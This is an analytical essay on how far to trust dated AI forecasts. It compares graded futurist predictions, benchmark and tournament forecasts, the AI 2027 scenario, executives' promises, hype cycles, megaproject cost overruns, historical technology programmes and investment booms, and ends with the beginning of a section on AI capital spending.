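| What counts as a success | Share of the 81 forecasts |
|---|---|
| A score above one half | 73% |
| A score of one half or more | 81% |
| Progress in a direction that researchers still pursue | 89% |

Under the last rule, a forecast can count as correct even if the technology doesn't exist. A company could use the same rule to claim success on almost any AI goal it misses.

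Some of Kott and Perconti's choices made the forecasts look less accurate. They removed caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available", and they graded in 2018, two years before the deadline. Other choices favored the forecasters. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and didn't count technologies that appeared without being forecast. It is hard to say whether these choices raised or lowered the score overall. The gap between information and physical technology is more trustworthy than the 0.76, because the same people graded both groups by the same rule.

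### How one futurist can score 7% and 86%

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990 and claims that 86% of them were right. Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, found that 7% of Kurzweil's were right.

The 86% comes from a count in which 115 of 147 predictions were rated correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, used that count in an article and linked to a list of the predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list and accepted 4 of the 59 predictions that seemed clear enough to rate.

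Much of the difference comes from how graders treat predictions with several parts. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers had arrived. A grader who split it into four predictions would have given it one out of four, and a generous grader might have accepted all of it because computers had become small. If every part must come true, predictions with many parts do badly even when the forecaster is fairly good. For example, if each of four parts has a 60% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the whole prediction has a 13% chance.

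Luu also refused to grade some predictions that Kurzweil's supporters would count as hits. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu concedes that this was technically true but considers the measure meaningless. That seems harsh, since Kurzweil gave a number and a date, and computers met them. Leaving it out hardly changes the total, though. Luu gets only 7 of 62 (11%) after adding the other predictions that one could arguably include.

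Graders' misreadings also tend to lower a forecaster's score. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that most random predictions are false, so a grader who misreads a prediction will usually mark it false.

A panel of volunteers has also graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the verdicts were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Luu objects to these percentages because the volunteers skipped different statements, and prefers to average the ratings for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 are then rated "true". But averaging makes it harder for a statement to be rated "true" when graders disagree. If seven out of ten call it "true" and three call it "weakly false", its average rating is "weakly true".

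| Grader | What counts as right | Kurzweil's score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamandis, in Luu | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Volunteers, in Slashdot | A verdict of "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |
| Volunteers, in Slashdot | A verdict of "true" | 12% |
| Luu | Every part true as written | 7% |
| Volunteers, in Luu | An average rating that rounds to "true" | 3% |

The graders didn't all grade the same predictions, so their grading rules can't explain the whole range of results. But the verdicts on OpenAI's research intern also changed with the criterion, even though the evidence was the same.

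Although the graders disagree about Kurzweil's accuracy, everyone in the table except his business partner puts it below 25%. The volunteers' verdicts on his predictions for 2019 were also considerably worse than an earlier set of verdicts for 2009, which suggests that his predictions became less accurate the further ahead he looked. Comparisons between forecasters are still useful when the same person graded them all. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and Steve Yegge, an engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, 50%.

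Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew the subject in detail and saw a lot of information inside those companies. This might be a reason to trust people who work at AI companies. The evidence is weak, because Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but picked the good forecasters from memory, already knowing they had done well. Steve Ballmer also had inside knowledge as head of Microsoft, but he wrongly said that the iPhone had "no chance" of a significant market share.

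The best base rate comes from the grader whose rule is closest to the forecaster's own criterion. If that criterion is strict and has several conditions, like the one for an automated researcher in March 2028, the rate should come from a strict grader.

### Old dates for human-level AI

People have been predicting human-level AI for longer than they have most other technologies, and with less success. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when it would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' predictions and to predictions whose dates had already passed.

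Many of the experts' predictions put the technology's arrival about twenty years after they were made. If the experts had known something useful about the date, their predictions should have clustered around a particular year and differed from non-experts' predictions. Twenty years is convenient because it is close enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will check soon.

The early optimists also underestimated the difficulty of the problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave the field its name. Its organisers thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could, in one summer, make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction.

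This record is a reason to distrust any single date for human-level AI, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular system will reach a particular score in two years. Today's forecasters can measure the progress of working systems, which those researchers could not do. When recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

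In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model then scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. A Google model called Minerva scored 50.3% that month, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025.

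The forecasters were also too low on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They expected a top score of 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Progress was slightly faster than forecast on a video benchmark and slower on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. The largest errors were on language models, which companies had just begun to make much larger, so the contest doesn't show that forecasters underestimate AI progress in general.

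Forecasters made a similar error in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen one time in 43, so its happening doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. But the same forecasters also underestimated results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts each time. The superforecasters' skill, which is well documented for politics and economics, didn't make up for what they didn't know about AI.

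A newer panel from the institute also underestimated AI progress, even after several years of fast improvement. It forecast a best score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, but models reached 33%.

These misses are partly due to the way benchmark scores usually rise, slowly near zero, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. A forecaster who sees a new benchmark at 7% and extends the last few points will guess much too low if the fast rise is about to start. The misses may also overstate progress, because companies work hardest on the benchmarks that people watch, and some scores depend on the harness (the software that runs the model on the test) or on problems the model has already seen. But the forecasters were asked to predict the scores, so these explanations only partly excuse their misses.

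### A forecast that was too fast

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later compared its quantitative predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They have since revised the estimate to "more like 75%".

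At 65% of the pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months, and at 75% it would happen after 32. This five-month difference matters little for a forecast to the end of 2031, but would matter a lot for a promise due in early 2028.

One of the scenario's misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where it had models at 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model was at about 81% in November. The benchmark's faulty tests could explain part of that shortfall. An average over many such measures also depends on which ones the graders include and how they weight them, and here the forecasters graded themselves. They deserve some credit for publishing a result that went against them, which Luu's futurists rarely did.

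The sizes of the errors don't support the conclusion that the truth lies halfway between the panels and *AI 2027*. Steinhardt's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points in ten months, and they rose by 43.4, more than seven times as much. Progress averaged 65% of the pace Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in *AI 2027*, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. Comparing the two is unfair to Steinhardt's forecasters, because MATH was their worst miss and the 65% is an average. Still, in 2025 a very aggressive scenario came closer to the measured pace of AI than many careful people expected.

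A good score on the scenario's early months is only weak evidence that its later months will be accurate. The early months mostly continue trends that were already obvious in April 2025, while the later months depend on AI speeding up its own development.

### Promises by executives

Naming a date can also help executives attract investors and staff or put pressure on competitors, and missing it usually does them little harm. But they control some of what they forecast, which should make them more accurate than outsiders.

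In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The forecast was wrong as a claim about all software. That October, Google, which uses AI coding tools heavily, said AI generated nearly half of its code, and most companies were probably well behind Google. Amodei maintained that the 90% figure was true within Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the claim about Anthropic was false on the most straightforward reading, though it might hold for some teams or if one also counts throwaway scripts.

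The claim fails a strict criterion. It passes a loose one, but nobody who heard "90% of the code" in March 2025 would have written that criterion. Amodei was right about the direction, and anyone who expected coding to stay mostly manual was further off. The second part of the claim, about essentially all code, is harder to grade because Amodei only said it "may" happen. Luu doesn't score such predictions, since they are true whatever happens.

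Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has predicted several dates by which AI would exceed human intelligence. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2024 he wrote that it would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Both dates had passed by the end of 2025, and AI had clearly not overtaken the best human researchers by then, because OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest.

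A forecast whose date keeps moving later can still be informative if the date moves more slowly than time passes. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that by 2011 medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, and in 2016 he expected this by 2029. The date had moved 18 years in 15, so the predicted wait had grown from 10 years to 13. Musk's date moved by about a year and a half between July 2020 and January 2026. He was wrong each time, but the predicted wait shrank, as one would expect if the event is approaching and his dates are too early. The wait would also shrink if he had become bolder, and his wording has changed over the years, so this is a weak test.

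OpenAI's research intern is the best recent example of a promise kept, though the company controlled both the work and how the goal was defined. Musk and Amodei made claims about the world outside their companies, or about a level of intelligence that nobody had defined. A handful of promises from three people is too few for a base rate, but they fit the older studies, where the results depended heavily on the rule for judging success.

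### Do steady trends explain the record?

One explanation for these results is that forecasters do well, or are too cautious, when they predict a measured quantity on a steady trend, but are too early when they predict how people will use a technology or how society will change. Albright's result for computing and the gap Kott and Perconti found between information and physical technology both support this explanation. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were better for computers and robots than for other technology, though they couldn't explain why.

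Dixon made this kind of error in 1998. He correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. Prices fell roughly as he expected, but people had no use for the extra lines. Amodei's claim about code is similar, because even if a model can write most code, millions of programmers still have to start using it in their daily work. Promises of self-driving cars are another well-known example.

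The participants in the 2022 tournament also fit the pattern. In the same months, they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but were too optimistic about how quickly green hydrogen would become cheap and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Unlike software, both of these technologies require large physical plants.

Other cases don't fit so well. Economic output and life expectancy are both measured quantities with long trends, but forecasts about the economy did worst in Mullins's sample, and Kurzweil got life expectancy badly wrong. When he wrote, it was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu shows that Kurzweil rounded this rate up to nearly half a year and assumed that it would accelerate. He would have made a much better forecast by extending the existing trend.

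Steady trends can also bend. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, found that one measure of the power of weapons, from longbows to tanks, follows a regular curve over seven centuries. The measure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Someone extending the old trend in 1835 would have expected a doubling by 1895, but the new rate implies a sixteenfold increase. The curve looks regular because Kott drew it in hindsight, knowing when the growth rate had changed.

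The large samples are a problem for the other half of the explanation. Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were too late as often as they were too early. If people generally forecast deployment too early, the totals should lean early, unless cautious forecasts of measured quantities offset them. Neither study published separate results for the two kinds of forecast, so such an offset is possible but unproven.

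The AI forecasting panels were too low because they expected less progress than the newest models were making, and MATH had hardly any trend to extend. *AI 2027* was too fast on quantities with a clear trend because it projected that they would speed up. Kurzweil made the same mistake with life expectancy. Extending the recent rate would probably have beaten both the panels and *AI 2027* on most of these questions, though not on MATH, where it would also have been far too low.

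This makes the explanation useful for some AI goals and not for others. Measured trends can help forecast benchmark scores for 2031, if the forecaster allows for a bend in the trend. They help less with OpenAI's automated researcher, which has to do whole projects in a real laboratory, and even less with goals for revenue or economic growth. For revenue and growth goals, the 18% success rate for economic forecasts is a more sensible starting point than the 80% for computing, even though the product is a computer program.

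## What hyped technologies, large programmes and investment booms delivered

Most of the forecasters in those studies wrote about technology that others would have to build. AI companies are paying to build the technology they make predictions about, so earlier efforts with money and organisations behind them may be a better comparison. Those efforts fall into three reference classes: hyped technologies, large construction projects, and national programmes and investment booms.

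### The hype cycle

Gartner publishes charts that place new technologies along a curve it calls the hype cycle. The curve starts when a possible breakthrough draws publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. Publicity builds to a "peak of inflated expectations", then interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment" as experiments fail and some suppliers close. Later versions of the product work better, and more companies find uses for it. Mainstream adoption takes off in the final stage, the "plateau of productivity".

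Believers in AI find this curve comforting because it shows a crash as a stage on the way to success. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) reports that the economics commentator Noah Smith expects AI to have an expensive build-out, a huge bust and then a slow revival. If most technologies followed that path, a forecaster could expect AI to recover from almost any disappointment before 2031.

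Gartner's hype cycle is open to doubt even before looking at the data. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, trace it to two theories, one that expectations overshoot and collapse, and another that technologies improve along the same S-shaped curve as benchmark scores. A technology can follow one pattern without the other. They also describe the charts as a strong influence on large companies' strategy and investment, so the charts may affect the outcomes they are supposed to predict. For example, an executive who postpones a purchase because a technology is heading for the trough helps to create the trough. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the evidence for the model because organisations use its supposed forecasting power to plan their marketing.

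The Economist tested the hype cycle against Gartner's own charts, extending 2016 work by the investor Michael Mullany. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. Mullany had similarly concluded that an "alarming number of technology trends are flashes in the pan".

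Some technologies succeed without a crash, though, so the success rate is not just the 20% that complete the cycle. Cloud computing, solar power and social media all spread fairly steadily. If the 20% are the four in ten that recover after entering the trough, then about 50% of all technologies enter it and 30% never come out. The remaining 50% either spread or fade without a crash. The share that ends in widespread use is therefore between 20% and 70%, a range too wide to be much help as a base rate.

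Whether a hyped technology appears to have succeeded also depends on how long the analyst waits before judging it. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a reprint of the opening of Mullany's article, discusses the first hype cycle chart, from 1995. It included object-oriented programming, a way of organising software that is now everywhere, and "emergent computing", which has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready in 1995 but took decades more to mature, so an analyst who checked after ten years would probably have called it a failure. AI itself attracted excitement in the 1960s and slumped in the 1970s and 1990s, and research interest was still declining as late as 2020.

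It is just as hard to tell where a technology is on the curve at the time. When The Economist published its test, the share prices of Western AI companies had fallen 10% from a peak the month before, and only 5.1% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. These could easily have been signs that the trough was starting, but the hyperscalers' capex more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. A bust may still come, but a forecaster who used the curve to date it would have been at least two years early.

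Technologies also get onto Gartner's charts by attracting attention, which takes little money. Issues in Science and Technology's *What’s Behind Technological Hype?* attributes much of the hype to online news and the professional incentives of people who promote innovation. Few of the other technologies on the charts ever received close to a trillion dollars a year in spending. Spending on that scale should make wide use of AI more likely, but it also raises the amount of use that would count as a success.

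### What large projects cost and deliver

The best-known data on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford researcher who has collected their budgets and results for decades. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public projects of eight types in 104 countries, completed between 1927 and 2013. Average costs exceeded estimates for every type, by between 24% (roads) and 85% (dams) after adjusting for inflation.

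Benefits came closer to the forecasts, averaging 94% of what planners had expected across the whole sample. The forecasts were fairly accurate for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants. Rail projects delivered 34% less benefit than forecast, with the shortfall mostly in passenger numbers, and rapid bus lines delivered 58% less.

A cost overrun and a benefit shortfall multiply, so two ordinary errors can turn an expected profit into a loss. Suppose a planner expects a railway to return $1.50 for every dollar it costs. With rail's average errors, costs are 1.40 times the estimate and benefits are 0.66 times the estimate, so the actual return is 1.50 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or about 71 cents per dollar.

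Some projects cost more than planned but deliver enough extra benefit to make up for it. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45% more than planned but delivered 90% more benefit, which made it profitable. The economist Albert Hirschman thought this was common. He argued that planners underestimate their own ingenuity as well as their difficulties, so it can be good that they don't know the real cost in advance. Defenders of AI spending sometimes argue similarly that nobody can foresee the technology's best uses. But Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in 80% of projects the extra benefits did not make up for the extra costs. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) covers only the 327 projects with data on both costs and benefits. Their average cost was 1.53 times the estimate, and their average benefit was 0.89 times the estimate.

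This evidence against Hirschman is good for bridges and railways but weaker for a new technology, because Flyvbjerg and Bester mostly had to measure benefits in the first year of operation. Researchers can count a railway's passengers in its first year, but people may need ten years to find the best uses for a new kind of machine.

Some cost overruns are far larger than the averages. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) lists overruns of 80% for the Channel Tunnel, 220% for Boston's Big Dig road tunnels and 1,400% for the Sydney Opera House. It reports that nine in ten megaprojects go over budget, that this happens in both the private and public sectors, and that the record has not improved in 70 years.

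Flyvbjerg later put together a much larger database, with more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. The summary of his book with Dan Gardner at Next Big Idea Club gives the results:

| What the project achieved | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget | nearly 48% |
| On budget and on time | 8.5% |
| On budget, on time and with the expected benefits | 0.5% |

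The figure in the first row is much better than the one in ten for megaprojects, probably because the larger database also covers other kinds of project. The last row is hard to reconcile with the benefits data. It implies that only about 6% of projects that were on budget and on time also delivered their benefits (0.5 ÷ 8.5). If benefits average 94% of the forecast, I would expect a far larger share to reach 100%, particularly among the best-run projects. Projects in the database's other fields may fall much further short of their forecast benefits, or projects without benefit data may count as failures. Until somebody explains the gap, the 8.5% is a better base rate than the 0.5%.

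### The critics and the reply

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who also study construction costs, criticise this work in unusually harsh language in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They object to the explanation in Flyvbjerg's original study of 258 transport projects, that costs overran because planners were too optimistic or deliberately gave low estimates. They also say he overstates the overruns by comparing the final cost with the budget when the decision to build was made. They would use the budget at the signing of the contract, which comes later and is usually closer to the final cost.

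Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the right starting point for measuring an overrun depends on the question. The contract budget is suitable for judging a builder, but judging whether decision-makers had good information requires the budget they saw when they decided. They are right, and the budget at the time of decision is also a better starting point for AI goals. Companies announce a campus or a research target long before they have signed all the contracts for it, so errors measured from the announcement should be larger still.

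The critics also complained that the sample was not representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had admitted this from the start, but they argue that the true overruns are probably worse, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide theirs. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it, and projects that go badly wrong also attract auditors and journalists, whose data could bias the sample toward large overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argue that the sample is big enough because the results are statistically significant, but significance only rules out chance, and even a very large sample can include too many projects that went badly.

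Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argue in a second reply, *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), that the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to plan for the best case, cannot explain the overruns because the data behind it have too many flaws. A simpler cause, involving neither optimism nor lying, could be the way proposals are selected. If ten equally good proposals have honest estimates, some too high and some too low by chance, a government that picks the cheapest will usually pick one whose estimate is too low and go over budget. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that this kind of selection may affect their data.

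A forecaster can use the record of cost overruns without settling the dispute about their causes. But the cause matters when someone claims that this time the estimates are careful. Careful estimates would prevent overruns that came only from optimism, but they help much less if overruns come from choosing the proposal that looks best. The same selection probably affects AI, because the companies with the most ambitious plans find it easiest to raise money and get noticed.

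### Programmes with a single target

Supporters of big AI plans often compare them to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo moon landings. Each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Goldman estimates that AI investment in 2026 will be 0.9% of world GDP, so AI is already a larger effort relative to the economy.

The Manhattan Project was secret, so it had no public deadline. In December 1942 its leaders told President Roosevelt that there was a good chance of having bombs in the first half of 1945, at a total cost of about $400 million. The first test was on 16 July 1945, roughly on time, but the project cost about $2 billion, nearly five times the estimate. Its managers could afford the overrun only because the country was at war.

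In May 1961, President Kennedy set a goal of landing astronauts on the moon and bringing them back alive before the end of the decade. Astronauts landed in July 1969. The goal was very well defined, and everyone could see whether it had been met.

The Human Genome Project may be a better comparison for AI. It began in 1990 with a plan to sequence human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. In 1998, more than halfway through, researchers had finished well under a tenth of it. Faster machines and competition from a private company then sped up the work, and the project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. Anyone who had extrapolated from the 1998 rate of progress would have predicted a much later finish. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003, though, and researchers did not fill the gaps until 2022.

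The Human Genome Project came much closer to achieving its technical goal than to fulfilling its wider promises. In 2000 President Clinton said that the genome would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". The genome has become a basic tool of medical research and has led to valuable treatments, but it has not revolutionised the treatment of most common diseases.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran for ten years from 1982, is the closest case in subject to current AI investment. The Japanese government spent roughly $400 million on computers that were supposed to reason with knowledge and understand ordinary language. Researchers built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but the machines did not converse or reason as promised, and cheaper general-purpose computers soon caught up with them. The European Union funded the Human Brain Project from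 2013 to 2023. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that simulating a human brain was possible within ten years. The project spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases and research software, but it did not reach its goal of simulating a human brain.

### Self-driving cars

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. By 2022, the self-driving industry had spent roughly $100 billion. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo that year, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

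Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years after the date Brin gave. In early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and investors valued it at $126 billion. Robotaxis are a working business but still a very small part of transport. Uber, by comparison, handles more than 200 million trips a week worldwide.

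Brin spoke of ordinary people using the cars, which became possible in Phoenix three years late. But most people who heard such promises expected to buy a car that drives itself anywhere, and that still doesn't exist. Gartner judged this well in 2016, when many car companies were still promising self-driving cars for around 2020. Its chart that year changed the time they would take to reach the mainstream from "5–10 years" to more than ten, according to Analytics India Magazine.

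The delay to driverless cars came mainly from rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A car that handles 99% of its driving well makes an impressive demonstration but still needs a driver. OpenAI's research agents may face the same problem, because a month-long project gives them many chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Unlike a car in traffic, though, a research agent can usually throw away a failed experiment and start again.

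### Two infrastructure booms

Most AI spending is private investment in infrastructure, so the investment booms may be a better comparison than the government programmes. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, Parliament approved some 9,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, and construction spending peaked the next year at around 7% of GDP, several times AI's present share. Companies never built about a third of the approved lines. Railway shares had lost more than half their value by 1850, and dividends were far below what promoters had promised, but the country got its rail network.

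In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, and the industry's total investment reached about 1.2% of US GDP in 2000. Many companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Most of the new fibre was unused when the market crashed, and the biggest builders, including WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt. Traffic eventually grew to use the network, and The Economist describes the cables as the infrastructure of today's internet.

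In both the railway and cable booms, the public did well but the original investors did badly. Optimists about AI often cite this to argue that even a crash would leave something useful behind. That is true of AI's buildings and power connections, but AI chips lose much of their value in several years, whereas railway lines and cables stay useful for decades. If demand for AI arrives ten years late, someone will have to buy most of the chips again.

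### Counting the cases

The outlays below are shares of GDP in the peak year, or yearly averages for the four smaller efforts. The Manhattan Project counts as on time because its aim was to build a bomb during the war.

| Case | Outlay | Goal | Promised date | Result | Met on time | Met late | Investors repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% of US GDP | Atomic bomb | During the war | Test in July 1945 | Yes | – | No investors |
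| Apollo | 0.4% of US GDP | Crewed moon landing and return | End of 1969 | Landing in July 1969 | Yes | – | No investors |
| Human Genome Project | Under 0.01% of US GDP | Human DNA sequence | 2005 | About 92% by 2003 | Yes | – | No investors |
| Fifth Generation | Under 0.01% of Japan's GDP | Reasoning, conversing computers | About 1992 | Fast machines, little use | No | No | No investors |
| Human Brain Project | Under 0.01% of EU GDP | Simulated human brain | About 2019–2023 | Atlases and software | No | No | No investors |
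| Self-driving cars | About 0.01% of world GDP | Driverless cars for ordinary people | 2017–2020 | Robotaxis in some cities | No | Partly | Not yet |
| Railway mania | About 7% of British GDP | National network, high dividends | No common date | About two thirds built | – | Yes, for the network | Mostly no |
| 1990s fibre | About 1.2% of US GDP | Capacity for explosive traffic growth | Around 2000 | Demand came years later | No | Yes | Mostly no |

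Three of the seven cases with a date met it (43%), but with so few cases the true rate could be very different. A standard correction when there are few cases estimates the rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes and n the number of cases, which gives 4/9, or 44%, here. The correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that a forecaster doesn't conclude that something is impossible because it failed three times out of three.

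The same method gives a 90% interval for the success rate. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, then after s successes in n cases the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of that distribution, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

| What counts | Successes | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
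| Goal met on time | 3 of 7 | 44% | 19–71% |
| The same, without Manhattan and Apollo | 1 of 5 | 29% | 6–58% |
| The same, also without the Genome Project | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1–45% |
| Goal met on time or late | 5 of 8 | 60% | 34–83% |
| The same, without Manhattan and Apollo | 3 of 6 | 50% | 23–77% |
| Private investors repaid | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |

These intervals are so wide that they rule out little. The first row is consistent with big technology programmes meeting their dates 20% of the time or 70% of the time. One grading decision can also change the estimate a lot. The first bomb test came 16 days after the end of the period that the project's leaders had given Roosevelt. A strict grader could count that as a miss, which would give 2 of 7 and an estimate of 33%. Counting self-driving cars as a late success would raise the estimate for goals met at all from 60% to 70%.

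More cases would narrow the interval for the on-time rate, but slowly. With 30 successes in 70 cases, it would still run from about 34% to 53%. The formula also assumes that the cases are random draws from one kind of event, but these weren't chosen at random.

### Which cases people remember

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded. If either had failed, few people would compare an AI programme to it today. In 1971 the US Congress greatly expanded cancer research, and some supporters hoped for a cure by the country's 200th birthday in 1976. Because that campaign also had public money and a date, it could be added to the first row, which would change the count to 3 of 8 and lower the estimate to 40%.

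Booms have the opposite problem, since people remember the ones that ended in a crash. Britain's earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, also involved wild speculation, but its long-term investors did reasonably well. Hardly anyone mentions it in discussions of AI. If it were included, 1 of 4 investor groups would have been repaid, and the estimate would rise from 20% to 33%.

So dropping the famous successes, as the table does, corrects only one of the two biases. It would be better to set the rule for including cases before looking at the results. For example, a forecaster could grade every American research programme since 1950 that had a public deadline and cost more than $1 billion. This would take months, and many of the failures would be hard to find.

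Flyvbjerg's data are better in this respect, because he included every project he could find reliable data for, whether or not anyone remembered it. But engineers had built most of these kinds of projects many times before. A forecaster can therefore use thousands of cases that only loosely resemble AI, or a handful that resemble it more closely but that people picked because they knew the outcomes. The large database is clearly better for forecasting whether a campus will open by a certain date. Neither set is good for forecasting progress toward an automated researcher, so there a forecaster should start from a wide range and give the details of the case a lot of weight.

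### What the successes had in common

The three programmes that met their dates seem to share three features. First, their science was mostly known at the start. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, rockets had already reached orbit when Kennedy spoke, and biologists could already sequence DNA, though too slowly. Second, each programme had one goal that outsiders could check. Third, each had a government that paid for the result and wanted it for itself, so nobody had to find customers.

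The first feature separates the successes from the failures quite well. Nobody knew in 2013 how much detail a brain simulation would need, or in 1982 whether faster logical inference would lead to understanding. The last feature doesn't separate them, because governments also paid for the Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project. Three yes-or-no features make eight combinations, and there are only seven dated cases, so someone who knows the results can nearly always find features that fit.

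People who are confident that AI investment will reach its goals compare it to the Human Genome Project, because companies already have a method that works and more computing power has improved its results for years. OpenAI's agents already complete some day-long tasks and are getting better at them, whereas the Human Brain Project never had a partly working simulation of a human brain to improve. OpenAI would also be the first user of its automated researcher, so it wouldn't need customers to reach that goal.

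Sceptics can reply that the Genome Project's researchers knew exactly how much work was left, because they had about three billion letters to read and could count the missing ones. There is no such count for the work left between an agent that finishes a third of its day-long tasks and one that carries out a sound month-long project. The Fifth Generation researchers also had working machines that made more inferences per second every year, but that turned out to be the wrong thing to measure. AI benchmarks are much closer to useful work than that measure was, though the difference between self-driving demonstrations and self-driving cars is a reason not to trust the benchmarks completely.

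The sceptics have a better case on revenue, which depends on millions of people and companies deciding to pay, as it did for the railways and the fibre networks. AI companies are in a stronger position than many of the fibre builders were, because their data centres are already heavily used. But the railways also had plenty of paying passengers in the 1840s, and their investors still lost money because they had paid for growth that came too slowly.

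## Whether the money, chips and power will arrive

AI companies are unlikely to reach many of their goals without most of the chips they have planned, even if customers pay enough. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how much computing power will be running by December 2031. Money is the easiest input to follow, because the biggest buyers publish their accounts.

### Can the companies pay?

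According to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, Moody's puts the 2026 capital spending of the five American hyperscalers and CoreWeave at over $800 billion, while the companies generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June. The gap of roughly $156 billion is inexact because the two periods differ by six months, but later accounts also show a gap. PYMNTS reports that in their latest quarter, the five largest of these companies spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its own spending.

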